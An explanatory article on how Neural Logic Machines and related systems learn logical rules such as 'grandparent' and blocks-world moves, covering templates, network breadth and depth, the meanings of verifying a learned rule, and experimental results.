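# How Neural Logic Machines and Recurrent Transformers learn logical rules, and why the rules are hard to verify

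## What is a logical rule, and what does it mean to verify one that a network has learned?

Neural rule learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns, from examples alone, to draw the conclusions that a logical rule would give. After training on family trees with the grandparents marked, such a network can mark the grandparents in a new family without being given a definition of "grandparent". The field lies between two older traditions. Symbolic systems search for rules in a formal language that people can read. Neural networks are trained by adjusting large tables of numbers until the outputs fit the examples, and whatever rule the network ends up applying is encoded in those numbers.

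Two networks are the main cases here. *Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that learns relations among objects, such as kinship or how blocks are stacked. The Recurrent Transformer (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) fills in constraint puzzles such as Sudoku. A good score doesn't show which rule either network has learned, or whether it will apply that rule to untested inputs.

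### Rules about objects

A predicate is a property of an object or a relation among several objects, and it is true or false of each choice of objects. Its arity is the number of objects it takes, so "is female" has arity one and "is a parent of" has arity two. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, gave eight facts about a family of nine people, named a to i. Person i is the mother of a, and a is the father of b and c. Person b is the father of d and e, c is the mother of f and g, and f is the mother of h. Logical notation puts the predicate first and, here, the parent before the child, so the fact about i and a is written mother(i,a).

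If a parent is a father or a mother, one line defines the grandparents:

```
grandparent(X,Y) ← parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y)
```

The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". Capital letters are variables, and their two quantifiers are implicit. The rule holds for all X and Y, and its right-hand side (the body) is true when there exists some Z who is a child of X and a parent of Y. Nine people make 81 ordered pairs, and the rule identifies seven of them as grandparent pairs. For instance, person i is a grandparent of b because a is a child of i and a parent of b.

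The rule contains no individual's name. Dong and colleagues call such rules "lifted", meaning that they apply uniformly to all objects, so the same rule works for a family of any size. A list of the seven pairs would be just as accurate for this family but useless for another. Networks do sometimes learn something closer to the list. Evans and Grefenstette describe how Joel Grus trained an ordinary network to play Fizz-Buzz, a counting game in which multiples of three become "Fizz" and multiples of five "Buzz". He trained it on numbers from 100 to 1024, and on every run it failed to generalise correctly to the numbers below 100.

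Most systems that learn explicit rules use only Horn clauses. Any rule of the form "A if B and C" is equivalent to "A, or not B, or not C", and a Horn clause is one in which at most one part of that list lacks a "not". In the grandparent rule, the only such part is the left-hand side (the head). A Horn clause cannot express "p(a) or p(b)", but reasoning with Horn clauses takes much less computation than reasoning with unrestricted ones (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020, *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*). There are also far fewer of them. If a rule's body is drawn from L available atoms (predicates with their arguments filled in), arbitrary combinations of "and", "or" and "not" allow 2^(2^L) different bodies, while the Horn form allows 2^L (*Inductive Logic Programming via Differentiable Deep Neural Logic Networks*, 2019). With four atoms, that is 65,536 bodies compared with 16.

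### Sudoku as a set of constraints

A constraint satisfaction problem (CSP) consists of variables, a set of possible values for each, and constraints on which values may occur together. A solution gives every variable a value so that all the constraints hold. Sudoku has 81 variables, one per cell, each with the digits 1 to 9 as possible values. The printed clues fix some of them, and no digit may occur twice in a row, a column or a three-by-three box. The row constraint fits on one line, as a clause with no head:

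```
← cell(R,C,N), cell(R,D,N), C ≠ D
```

Here cell(R,C,N) means that the cell in row R and column C holds the digit N, and the empty left side means that the combination on the right is forbidden. So no row may hold the same digit in two different columns. This is also a lifted rule, and it replaces 2,916 separate prohibitions (9 rows × 36 pairs of columns × 9 digits).

The row constraint only excludes digits, whereas the grandparent rule yields a new fact when given the right facts about parents. To complete the grid, a solver also needs the requirement that each cell hold some digit. That requirement, "1 or 2 or 3 …" up to 9, has nine parts without a "not", so it is not a Horn clause. A solver may have to try a value, run into a contradiction and go back. A network that completes Sudoku grids therefore needs both the constraints and some procedure for getting from them to the solution,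 and either could be wrong without the other.

### Learning explicit rules by search

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the older, symbolic way of learning rules from examples. The user supplies background facts and positive and negative examples of the target predicate. The system looks for a set of rules, called a hypothesis, that together with the background facts entails every positive example and none of the negative ones. In the family above, the eight facts are the background, the seven grandparent pairs are the positive examples and the other 74 pairs are the negative ones.

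The number of possible hypotheses is a problem. A hypothesis is a set of rules, so each additional possible rule doubles the number of hypotheses. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) describes a simple task in which a rule may contain at most four literals (atoms, negated or not) and four variables. These limits still allow at least 3,183,545 rules and therefore at least 2 to the power 3,183,545 hypotheses, a number with nearly a million digits.

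Even for the nine-person family, there are many possible definitions of grandparent. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020) gives a formula for counting them. With three variables, a two-place predicate can take its arguments in nine ways, so there are nine possible heads and, with father and mother available, 18 possible body atoms. Choosing one or two of those atoms gives 171 possible bodies, and combining these with the nine heads gives 1,539 rules. Without a word for "parent", a definition of grandparent takes four rules (father of a father, father of a mother, and so on). There are about 233 billion ways to choose up to four rules out of 1,539. This is an upper bound, because it counts the same rule again whenever its variables change names. Allowing a third atom in the body raises the bound to about 260 trillion.

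So every ILP system restricts the space before or during the search, usually with a language bias, which limits the predicates, the number of variables and the shapes of rule that the system will consider. *Learning Logic Programs By Discovering Where Not to Search* (Cropper and Hocquette, 2022) explains why even modest limits help. A hypothesis is a set of rules, so ruling out one rule also rules out every hypothesis that contains it, which is half of them. According to *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025), the existing families of ILP systems all depend on an expert to choose these limits, and the paper proposes that a large language model write the bias instead. In *ALBI* (2026), the language model proposes the rules themselves, and an interpreter for the logic language Prolog tests each proposal against the examples. The tests are still exact, but the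 language model isn't guaranteed to reach every hypothesis eventually, as a solver that enumerates the space is.

### What a rule template fixes

A rule template is a form, fixed by hand in advance, which every rule that the system considers must have. Evans and Grefenstette used templates in differentiable ILP, a system that learns explicit rules by the training method of neural networks. Each of their templates is a pair (v, int). The number v is how many variables the body may contain beyond those in the head. The flag int is 0 if the body may use only the predicates given in the data, and 1 if it may use predicates that the system itself defines, including ones it invents. Every body has exactly two atoms. A set of templates that suits the grandparent problem is:

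```
grandparent, only clause:      (v = 1, int = 1)
invented predicate, clause 1:  (v = 0, int = 0)
invented predicate, clause 2:  (v = 0, int = 0)
```

The first line leaves room for one person in between and for the use of an invented predicate. The other two require a definition of that predicate directly from father and mother, with no third person involved. The system then generates every clause that fits, leaving out those that are circular, that repeat another clause in a different order, or whose head contains a variable missing from the body. By those rules the first line yields 266 clauses and each of the other two yields 30, which makes 239,400 candidate programs in place of billions. (The worked example in the paper amounts to learning "ancestor" from "parent", and its two templates generate 8 and 58 clauses.)

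Differentiable ILP does not try the candidates one at a time. It attaches a trainable weight to each pair of clauses that could define a predicate, turns the weights into probabilities, and applies all the pairs at once in proportion. Truth becomes a number between 0 and 1, "and" becomes multiplication, and "there is some Z" becomes taking the largest value over all Z. If parent(a,b) has the value 0.9 and parent(b,d) the value 0.8, then grandparent(a,d) gets 0.72, unless some other person in between gives more. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for nudging a network's numbers in whatever direction reduces its error, then shifts the probability towards clauses that fit the examples. At the end Evans and Grefenstette print every clause whose probability exceeds 0.1. For the family they got:

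```
grandparent(X,Y) ← pred1(X,Z), pred1(Z,Y)
pred1(X,Y) ← father(X,Y)
pred1(X,Y) ← mother(X,Y)
```

The invented predicate pred1 is "parent". Of 200 runs from different random starting weights, 96.5% produced a program that generalised correctly to new data.

The printed program matches the trained system exactly only if all the probability has settled on one choice of clauses. On tasks with clean data it did, unless training got stuck. With many mislabelled examples, the probability can stay spread out. The 0.1 cut-off for printing, which Evans and Grefenstette admit is arbitrary, can then produce a simpler program than the mixture the system applies.

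The templates keep the search small and the result readable. They also help the system generalise, because it can express only lifted rules. After learning "Fizz" from the integers 0 to 6, it had a program that works for integers of any size. However, the designer must guess the form of the rule. If the designer had set v to 0 in all three lines, no clause could have contained the person in the middle, and training could not have found the grandparent rule. A looser template reduces this risk but enlarges the search, and a very tight one comes close to writing the answer. Cropper and Dumančić describe a stricter kind of template, the metarule. Their example for grandparent is the chain P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), R(C,B), which leaves only the names P, Q and R to fill in. By the bound in *Learning higher-order logic programs* (2019), three available names allow at most 27 such clauses.

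Evans and Grefenstette regard the need for templates as the key weakness of ILP systems, including their own. They tried using a cluster of machines to enumerate the templates automatically, but this worked only with a massive amount of computation. Memory limits also restricted them to predicates of arity two or less, which excludes the three-place cell predicate in the Sudoku clause above. Dong and colleagues also criticize ILP mainly for its reliance on hand-written templates, among other things, and their Neural Logic Machine uses small trained networks instead of clauses.

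### Multi-layer perceptrons and attention layers

The small networks are multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP takes a list of numbers and passes it through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed curve. One common curve, the sigmoid, maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A single sigmoid unit can behave like "and" when its inputs are 0 or 1. With weights of 20 on two inputs and a constant of −30, the sum is 10 when both inputs are 1 and −10 or lower otherwise, so the output is very nearly 1 or very nearly 0. With a constant of −10, the same unit computes "or". Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so an MLP can approximate any logical combination of its inputs. Gradient descent finds the weights, which are seldom round numbers like these.

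An attention layer works on a list of items, such as the 81 cells of a Sudoku, each represented by a vector (a row of numbers). It multiplies each vector by three learned tables of weights to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update an item, the layer computes the dot product of that item's query with every item's key, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It scales these scores down and converts them into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of roughly 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The item's output is the average of all the values, using those weights. How much information moves from one item to another therefore depends on what their vectors contain. A Transformer alternates attention layers with MLPs that process each item separately.

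### Three meanings of "verified"

People who write that someone has verified a learned rule can mean three rather different things.

The first way to verify a rule is to read it and judge whether it is right. This can be done as soon as the rule is explicit, and it takes a few seconds for the three-line program above. Evans and Grefenstette list this among the advantages of ILP, but add that long programs with many invented predicates are harder to read. Even a short program can take effort. When their system was trained to learn "less than" from pairs of handwritten digits, it sometimes found a program that counts up from the left number and checks whether the right number is among the integers it generates. The program has only four short clauses, but a reader still has to work to understand it.

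The second is proof, or formal verification. It needs a specification that states exactly what the output must be, or must satisfy, for every allowed input. For Sudoku, the specification could require that the output be the solution for every puzzle that has only one. A proof then shows that the system meets the specification on all allowed inputs, including those nobody has tried. An explicit rule does not come with a proof, but it is already in a language that proofs can use. If the specification defines a grandparent as a father or mother of somebody's father or mother, then substituting the two pred1 clauses into the first line gives that definition, and the argument covers families of every size. Other programs can be harder to prove correct. Cropper and Dumančić note that no general procedure can decide whether one clause entails another, though a narrower syntactic check, which tests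 whether substituting for one clause's variables can turn it into part of the other, always terminates. A proof about a printed rule applies to a network only if the network computes that rule.

The third is testing, which means running the system on a sample of inputs and finding no failure. It works on both explicit rules and opaque networks, but it covers only the sampled inputs. Evans and Grefenstette cite networks trained to add ten-digit numbers that may still succeed at twenty digits but deteriorate at a hundred. Testing such a network only up to twenty digits would not reveal the problem.

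Testing a system and reading its rules can also lead to different conclusions on ordinary inputs, without any jump in size. In *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, de Jong and Sha (2019) showed this with neural theorem provers, systems that represent predicates as points in space and fill in rule templates by moving the points. They generated artificial data with a known rule planted in it and gave the system the correct template. Only because they had planted the rule could they measure both how well the system predicted facts and how often it recovered the rule. When the rule had two binary predicates in its body, the system scored 0.89 at ranking true facts above false ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but recovered the rule in only about one run out of fifty. With one binary predicate in the body, the ranking score averaged 0.98, but the system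 still recovered the rule only 58% of the time. Training settled too early on whichever proof scored best at the start, and a version that kept more candidates did far better.

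## How does a Neural Logic Machine apply rules without templates?

A Neural Logic Machine (NLM) represents the predicates in the data as arrays of numbers and computes new predicates from them layer by layer, rather than choosing from a list of candidate clauses. The designer sets the number of layers, the maximum arity and the number of predicates each layer produces. Training determines what condition each new predicate expresses.

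### Predicates as arrays of numbers

Dong and colleagues represent a predicate as a tensor, an array of numbers with one axis for each object the predicate takes. A one-place predicate is a list with one entry per object, and a two-place predicate is a table with one entry per ordered pair. A predicate that takes no objects, such as "some block is clear", is a single number. Each entry is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the probability that the predicate is true of those objects. Input entries are normally exactly 0 or 1, and anything the data do not list as true counts as false.

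The arrays leave out combinations in which the same object occurs twice. With m objects, a two-place predicate therefore has m(m−1) entries and a three-place predicate has m(m−1)(m−2). This doesn't limit what the network can represent, because a separate one-place predicate can hold the values of p(x,x).

Take three blocks and the ground. Block A is on block B, and B and C are on the ground. If the ground counts as an object, there are four objects, and the predicate On(x,y), "x is directly on y", has 12 entries:

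| x (row), y (column) | A | B | C | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Ground | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The one-place predicate IsGround is the list 0, 0, 0, 1. The network should learn which objects an agent can pick up. According to Dong and colleagues, an object is moveable if it is not the ground and nothing is on it:

```
Moveable(x) ← not IsGround(x), and there is no y with On(y,x)
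```

### What one layer does

Each layer has a group of predicates for every arity from 0 to the breadth B. The layer computes its group of arity r from the previous layer's predicates of arity r−1, r and r+1. Their arrays have different shapes, so two operations convert them to the same shape.

Expand adds a variable at the end. It turns p(x) into a two-place predicate q(x,y) that has the same value for every y. Reduce removes the last variable. For each x, it takes the maximum of p(x,y) over all y, which corresponds to "there exists a y", and also the minimum, which corresponds to "for all y". If the entries are 0 or 1, the maximum is 1 when at least one entry is 1, and the minimum is 1 only when all of them are. Reduce keeps both results, so each predicate becomes two. The layer then puts everything together in one intermediate tensor:

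```
I(i,r) = Concat( Expand(O(i−1, r−1)), O(i−1, r), Reduce(O(i−1, r+1)) )
```

Here O(i−1, r) is the output of layer i−1 for arity r, and Concat places the arrays side by side. At the lowest and highest arity, one of the three parts doesn't exist.

Next, Permute collects the values for every order of the same objects. For the pair (x,y), it supplies both p(x,y) and p(y,x). Three objects have six orders, and r objects have r! (r factorial). A multi-layer perceptron that ends in a sigmoid, written σ, turns these values into new predicates:

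```
O(i,r) = σ( MLP( Permute(I(i,r)) ; θ(i,r) ) )
```

The perceptron uses the same trained weights, θ, for every choice of objects. The rules are therefore lifted, meaning the perceptron can't treat A differently from C unless their predicates differ.

In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the perceptrons have no hidden layers, so a single sigmoid unit computes each new predicate. One unit can compute "and", "or" and "not", but the network needs another layer to compute "exactly one of these two".

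*Sparse and Local Networks for Hypergraph Reasoning* (Xiao, Kaelbling and colleagues, 2023) gives a one-layer example. Person x is a son of y if x is male and y is a parent of x. Expand copies male(x) to every pair (x,y), and Permute puts parent(y,x) next to parent(x,y). The perceptron then has four values for each pair: whether x is male, whether y is male, and whether each is a parent of the other. A unit with weights of 10 on male(x) and parent(y,x), zero on the other two and a constant of −15 computes "son".

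### The blocks example in numbers

The Moveable rule takes two layers. It needs "something is on x", which is the maximum down each column of the On(x,y) table. Reduce removes only the last variable, so applying it directly to On(x,y) takes the maximum along each row instead. The result is 1, 1, 1, 0, which means "x is on something" and is true of all three blocks. The network must therefore swap the variables before reducing. Within a layer, Permute comes after Reduce, so the first layer swaps the variables and the second reduces the result.

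In the first layer, the two-place group can compute:

```
Under(x,y) = σ( 20·On(y,x) − 10 )
```

This is σ(10), or 0.99995, for the pairs (B,A), (Ground,B) and (Ground,C). For the other nine pairs, it is σ(−10), or 0.00005. The one-place group needs a similar unit to copy IsGround, since the second layer has access only to the first layer's output. (Some of the networks instead append the original predicates to the output of every layer, an arrangement known as a residual connection.)

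In the second layer, Reduce takes the maximum of Under(x,y) over y. The result can be called HasTop(x), and it is nearly 1 for B and the ground and nearly 0 for A and C. One more unit combines it with IsGround. The table shows the output for two sets of weights, with the inputs rounded to 0 and 1:

| Object | IsGround | HasTop | σ(5 − 10·IsGround − 10·HasTop) | σ(2 − 4·IsGround − 4·HasTop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
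| A | 0 | 0 | σ(5) = 0.993 | σ(2) = 0.881 |
| B | 0 | 1 | σ(−5) = 0.007 | σ(−2) = 0.119 |
| C | 0 | 0 | σ(5) = 0.993 | σ(2) = 0.881 |
| Ground | 1 | 1 | σ(−15) = 0.0000003 | σ(−6) = 0.002 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, both units classify A and C as moveable and B and the ground as not moveable. They express the same rule, as does any unit with a positive constant and two negative weights that are each larger in size than the constant. Even a weight of zero on IsGround would give the right answers, because the ground has at least one block on it in every blocks world. No example could therefore distinguish the rule with the IsGround condition from the rule without it.

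A third layer can work out which moves are allowed. An object is placeable, meaning that a block can go on top of it, if it is the ground or has nothing on it. The second layer can compute this by changing one sign: σ(5 + 10·IsGround − 10·HasTop) is 0.993 for A, C and the ground and 0.007 for B. In the third layer, Expand turns both lists into tables, and Permute makes the values of both objects available for each pair:

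```
ValidMove(x,y) = σ( 10·Moveable(x) + 10·Placeable(y) − 15 )
```

The result is 0.992 for moving C onto A and 0.007 for moving B onto A. However, these weights work only if the previous layer's outputs are close to 0 or 1. If the Moveable and Placeable units used 1 and 2 in place of 5 and 10, each would still put every object on the correct side of 0.5. But ValidMove would give only 0.41 for moving C onto A, which is below 0.5 even though the move is valid. So whether a unit's weights are good enough also depends on later layers.

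### What takes the place of templates

Evans and Grefenstette's templates allowed only two atoms in the body of a rule. A unit in an NLM receives all the predicates of neighbouring arities, with their arguments in every order. It can give a large weight to any number of them and a weight near zero to the rest. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025), which builds on NLMs, treats each layer as a small search space of rules. A single layer can produce only a limited variety of predicates, but later layers add to that variety by building on earlier ones.

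The NLM still restricts the form of the rules. Dong and colleagues describe Expand, Reduce and the logical combination as neural versions of "meta-rules". *Differentiable Logic Machines* (2021) says the network has "a strong architectural inductive bias", meaning that its wiring favours some rules over others before training begins. But unlike templates, this wiring is the same for every task.

The designer still has to set the depth and breadth for each task. Dong and colleagues used four layers of breadth 3 for grandparents, seven layers of breadth 2 for the blocks world, and five layers of breadth 4 for finding the nodes of a graph that have exactly two outgoing edges. Choosing these settings requires some idea of how complicated the rule is, but much less detail than writing a template. A network that is larger than necessary takes more computation, while one that is too small cannot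 learn the rule.

### How layers carry out Horn clauses

Dong and colleagues prove that an NLM can apply any set of Horn clauses that has no circular definitions, provided that the network has enough depth, breadth and predicates per layer. They first show how to build a network for one clause. Their example has four variables:

```
p(x1,x3,x4) ← p1(x1,x2), p2(x2,x3)
```

If p1 and p2 both mean "parent", this is the grandparent rule with an extra variable, x4. It occurs only in the head, so the conclusion holds for every x4. The construction has four steps:

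1. Expand gives both body predicates the same three variables. p1(x1,x2) becomes a three-place predicate that doesn't depend on x3, and p2(x2,x3) becomes one that doesn't depend on x1.
2. Permute lines up the two predicates so that they refer to the same three objects, and a unit computes "and". The result is p′(x1,x3,x2), with x2 in last place.
3. Reduce takes the maximum over x2, which gives p″(x1,x3).
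4. Expand adds x4, with the same value for every choice of x4.

The first two steps fit into one layer, and the others take a layer each, so three layers of breadth 3 are enough. In the family from the previous section, i is the mother of a, and a is the father of b. In the first layer, the entry of p′ for x1 = i, x3 = b and x2 = a is close to 1. The maximum over x2 in the second layer then makes p″(i,b) close to 1.

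To handle several clauses, Dong and colleagues order them so that each clause uses only predicates that are in the data or defined by earlier clauses. They then stack the clauses' networks in that order. If two clauses define the same predicate, as the father and mother clauses do for "parent", an additional network combines them with "or". The proof doesn't cover recursive definitions, such as "an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor", because they use the predicate they define and so can't be ordered this way.

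The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. For example, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressiveness and Generalization of Hypergraph Neural Networks*, trained networks to detect whether a graph contains four nodes that are all linked to one another. A breadth of 4 is enough in theory, but they could not reliably train such a network to perfect accuracy, and they did not know why.

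In another respect, NLMs can do more than the proof shows. The Moveable rule is equivalent to "x is moveable, or x is the ground, or something is on x". None of these three parts has a "not", so the rule isn't a Horn clause, yet two layers can compute it. Luo and colleagues note that, with enough layers and breadth, an NLM can learn to realise any formula of first-order logic, which is the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists".

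### Weights, computation and memory

Dong and colleagues estimate that an NLM with D layers and at most C predicates in each group has on the order of D·C² weights, regardless of the number of objects. With eight predicates in every group, as in their experiments, and a breadth of 3, a middle layer has 200 weights and constants for arity zero, 264 for arity one, 520 for arity two and 776 for arity three, or 1,760 in total. The four-layer network for grandparents therefore has at most about 7,000 weights and constants, whether the family has 20 members or 100.

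The amount of computation does depend on the number of objects, m. It is of order m^B·D·C², because the network applies its perceptrons to every choice of up to B objects. With breadth 3, a family of 20 has 6,840 ordered triples and a family of 100 has 970,200. Greater breadth also adds computation because Permute produces 6 orders for three objects and 24 for four. Dong and colleagues say that the computation required by differentiable ILP grows exponentially with the number of predicates, while that of an NLM grows only polynomially. This let them use the many intermediate predicates that the blocks world requires.

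They advise keeping the number of objects below about 1,000. A thousand people form almost a billion ordered triples. With eight predicates and four bytes per number, the three-place group of a single layer would need about 32 gigabytes. A 24-gigabyte graphics card ran out of memory when Xiao and colleagues tried to train an NLM on families of 2,000 people.

Most of those entries are close to zero, since few people are related in any particular way. Xiao and colleagues therefore developed a version that stores only the non-zero entries. During training, a penalty keeps the number of these entries low, and the network processes only a small sample of the family at a time. This version could train on families of 2,000, and on two family tasks its memory use grew roughly with the square of the number of people instead of the cube. Because the sampling assumes that the relevant people are closely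 connected, Xiao and colleagues warn that the method may fail when a rule involves a long chain of relatives, as in detecting fifth cousins.

### How breadth limits the rules

A rule can have more variables than the network's breadth, as long as it doesn't need all of them at once. Dong and colleagues write out part of a strategy for the blocks world, in which an agent has to rebuild a target arrangement. A block should move if it is clear and some block below it is out of place. As a single formula, this rule uses three variables: x for the block, y for a block below it, and z for the counterpart of y in the target arrangement. But a network of breadth 2 can first compute "y matches its counterpart" as a one-place predicate, then apply the rest of the rule using only x and y.

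Luo and colleagues show that if a formula can be written with B variables, counting a reused variable only once, then some NLM of breadth B can compute it. They also show that for every B, there are formulas with B variables that no NLM of breadth B−1 can compute, however many layers it has.

A network of breadth 2 cannot detect triangles, for example. Whether six objects are linked in a ring or in two separate triangles, each object is linked to exactly two others and not to the remaining three. In every layer of the network, all objects therefore have the same values, as do all linked pairs and all unlinked pairs. These values are also the same in both graphs, so the network must give the same answer for both. A network of breadth 3 can process three objects together and check whether all three links exist.

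The exact result assumes a logic that can also count ("there are at least n objects such that …"). To count, Reduce has to add up the values. The original NLM takes their maximum or minimum instead, so it needs more variables to count. For example, Dong and colleagues express "x has exactly two outgoing edges" with a rule that x has edges to two different objects b and c, and to no other object d. This rule uses four variables, and their network had breadth 4. With addition, breadth 2 would be enough, because the network could add up x's outgoing edges.

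However, addition can make a network less accurate on groups larger than those it was trained on. A sum over 80 people can be much larger than any sum in training on 20, while a maximum of numbers between 0 and 1 never exceeds 1. When Luo and colleagues trained networks of breadth 3 to identify grandparents in families of 20, both versions reached 100% accuracy at that size. In families of 80, the version with the maximum stayed at 100%, and the version with the sum fell to 35.7%.

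### How depth limits the rules

The network's depth limits how many deduction steps it can chain together. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) relates the number of layers to the number of nested quantifiers in a formula. The formula "There is an x such that for all y and all z, p(x,y,z)" has three quantifiers and takes three layers, one for each Reduce.

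For many rules, a larger input doesn't require more steps. There is always one person between a grandparent and a grandchild, so a network that has learned the grandparent rule on 20 people can apply it to 100. But deciding whether a path connects two nodes of a graph can take more steps in a larger graph, because the path can be longer.

How fast the required number of layers grows with path length depends on the network's breadth. A network of breadth 2 can mark the starting node and spread the mark to all neighbours in each round, so it needs a number of layers proportional to the path length. Luo and colleagues prove that breadth 2 allows no fundamentally faster method. They compare two graphs, each made of two separate chains. The start and target are at opposite ends of the same chain in the first graph and on different chains in the second. The network can't distinguish the graphs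 until it has enough layers for information from the two ends to meet.

With breadth 3, the network can join a path from x to z with one from z to y to get a path from x to y. In each pair of layers, the first combines the two paths for each triple (x, y, z) and the second takes the maximum over z, so each pair doubles the path length the network can handle. Four layers are enough for paths of up to 4 edges, and twenty layers for up to 1,024.

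Even so, no fixed number of layers is enough for paths of every length. An NLM with fixed depth and weights is equivalent to a finite first-order formula, and a classical result in logic shows that no such formula can express whether two nodes are connected in graphs of every size. Evans and Grefenstette's system could express "ancestor" as a recursive rule, which an interpreter can apply as many times as needed. An NLM of fixed depth can only learn a bounded version, such as "ancestor within eight generations".

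Dong and colleagues accounted for this in their path-finding task. They trained on graphs of at most 12 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 50, but the start and the target were at most five steps apart in training and four steps apart in the test. The test therefore showed that the network could handle more objects, but not that it could handle longer paths.

Mao and colleagues tested the limit by training NLMs of breadth 2 to plan truck routes between cities, using maps with fewer than 10 cities. A three-layer network succeeded every time on maps with 10 cities, but only 30% of the time with 30 cities and 23% with 50. A network with n/5 + 1 layers for n cities (3 layers for 10 cities, 7 for 30 and 11 for 50) succeeded every time at all three sizes.

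A network can be given more layers after training only if some of its layers share the same weights. For connectivity, Luo and colleagues repeated one layer a number of times proportional to the logarithm of the number of nodes. After training on graphs with 10 nodes, the network of breadth 3 that used the maximum scored 100% on graphs with 80. In both studies, people chose the formula for the depth, which required knowing how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Dong and colleagues left it to future work to have the network set its own depth.

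A fixed depth restricts the network less when it controls an agent, because the network runs again after every move. In another test by Mao and colleagues, the agent had to clear everything off a particular block. A three-layer network succeeded every time, even with 50 blocks, since an agent that keeps moving blocks with nothing on top to the table will eventually finish. But it took 15.7 moves on average, compared with 3.5 for a network whose depth increased with the number of blocks.

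## What did Neural Logic Machines learn in the experiments?

Dong and colleagues trained NLMs on 13 tasks and tested them on problems with up to five times as many objects. On the ten tasks about family trees and graphs, the network learned from correct answers. On the other three (sorting, path finding and the blocks world), it controlled an agent that earned a reward for completing the task. In the main results, the NLMs scored 100% on all 13 tasks, but nearly one training run in five did not meet the paper's standard for success.

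"Neural Logic Machines" compared NLMs with differentiable ILP and with a memory network, a neural network that stores the facts as a list and reads it several times before answering.

### Family trees and graphs

In the family tasks, each NLM was told who is whose son, daughter, father and mother. It had to work out who has a father or a sister, and who is whose grandparent, uncle or maternal great-uncle (a brother of one of the mother's parents). Dong and colleagues generated the families at random, adding one person at a time and arranging marriages between single people. Each training family had 20 members, and the training data included the right answer for every person or pair. On new families of 20 and of 100, the NLMs got every answer right on all five tasks.

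The graph tasks had the same design, with 10 nodes in training and 10 or 50 in testing. The network had to decide whether a node is next to a red one, whether a path of at most four (or six) edges connects two nodes, and whether a node has exactly one (or two) outgoing edges. The NLMs again scored 100% at both sizes.

The memory network did much worse on large families. For grandparents in families of 100, it scored 63.7% when true and false pairs were given equal total weight, and a program that always answered "no" would score 50%. The network classified 97.7% of all pairs correctly, but the same program would score about 96% or more on that measure, because nobody has more than four grandparents and so at most 400 of the 9,900 ordered pairs are grandparent pairs. One possible reason for the network's poor result is that its input, unlike an NLM's, included an identifying number for each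 person, so it could learn facts about particular numbers.

Differentiable ILP matched the NLMs on all five family tasks and on four of the five graph tasks. It could not be applied to the fifth, the rule for exactly two outgoing edges, because that rule needs an invented predicate of arity three. So on simple relations, the NLMs were no more accurate than a system that prints its rules. Their advantages were that they needed no hand-written templates and could handle harder tasks.

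Dong and colleagues also tried a version in which each node carried an image of a handwritten digit, and the network had to find the nodes next to a 0. They trained an image-recognition network and an NLM together on graphs of 10 nodes, and the combination scored 99.4% on graphs of 50 nodes.

### Sorting, path finding and the blocks world

The other three tasks used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the successful ones more likely. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task within a move limit and lost 0.01 for each move.

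In the sorting task, each move swaps two numbers in an array. In path finding, each move takes the agent to a neighbouring node. In the blocks world, the agent moves one block at a time until the blocks match a target arrangement. The input consists of true-or-false comparisons, such as whether one block is higher than another. With 50 blocks there are 102 objects (the blocks and the ground in both arrangements), and each ordered pair has 12 comparisons, according to Dong and colleagues' demonstration page.

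The table gives the share of problems each agent completed and the average number of moves it took when it did:

| Task | NLM, 10 objects | NLM, 50 objects | Memory network, 10 objects | Memory network, 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100%, 8 moves | 100%, 45 moves | 100%, 22 moves | 90%, 987 moves |
| Path finding | 100%, 4 moves | 100%, 4 moves | 45%, 13 moves | 12%, 43 moves |
| Blocks world | 100%, 12 moves | 100%, 84 moves | 0% | 0% |

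Differentiable ILP has no results here because it could not handle problems of this complexity. Training used arrays of 4 to 10 numbers, graphs of 3 to 12 nodes and worlds of 2 to 12 blocks, so only the tests with 50 objects exceed the training sizes.

The number of moves gives some idea of how the agents solved the tasks. In every path-finding test problem, the target was exactly four steps away, so an average of four moves means that the agent always took a shortest path. Sorting a random array of n numbers takes at least n − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) swaps on average, which is 7.1 for 10 numbers and 45.5 for 50. The NLM's average was close to the minimum for both sizes.

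The blocks-world agent was less efficient. An agent can solve the problem without planning by putting every block on the ground and then building the target. Dong and colleagues generated arrangements by randomly placing each new block on the ground or on top of an existing stack. For such arrangements, the strategy without planning averages about 12 moves with 10 blocks and about 81 with 50. The NLM did no better, averaging 12 and 84. It did learn to reach the target at sizes it had never seen, while the memory network could not reach it at any size, but the scores are not evidence that the NLM learned to plan an efficient route.

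### The curriculum and the auxiliary task

An agent that earns points only for finishing a problem will rarely finish a large one by luck, so it has little to learn from. Dong and colleagues therefore started the agent on small problems. They grouped the training problems into lessons by number of objects, which gave 11 lessons for the blocks world, from 2 blocks to 12. At regular intervals the agent took an exam on new problems from its three most recent lessons, and it advanced only if it reached the pass mark. In the blocks world, the pass mark rose by half a percentage point per lesson, from 95% to 100%.

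The agent also trained on problems from its exams. Those it solved went into one pool and those it failed went into another. Training drew 60% of its problems from the solved pool in the blocks world and half in the other tasks. Dong and colleagues say this balance keeps the agent from getting stuck on a mediocre strategy. Sorting needed at most 1,000 practice episodes, path finding 24,000 and the blocks world 50,000.

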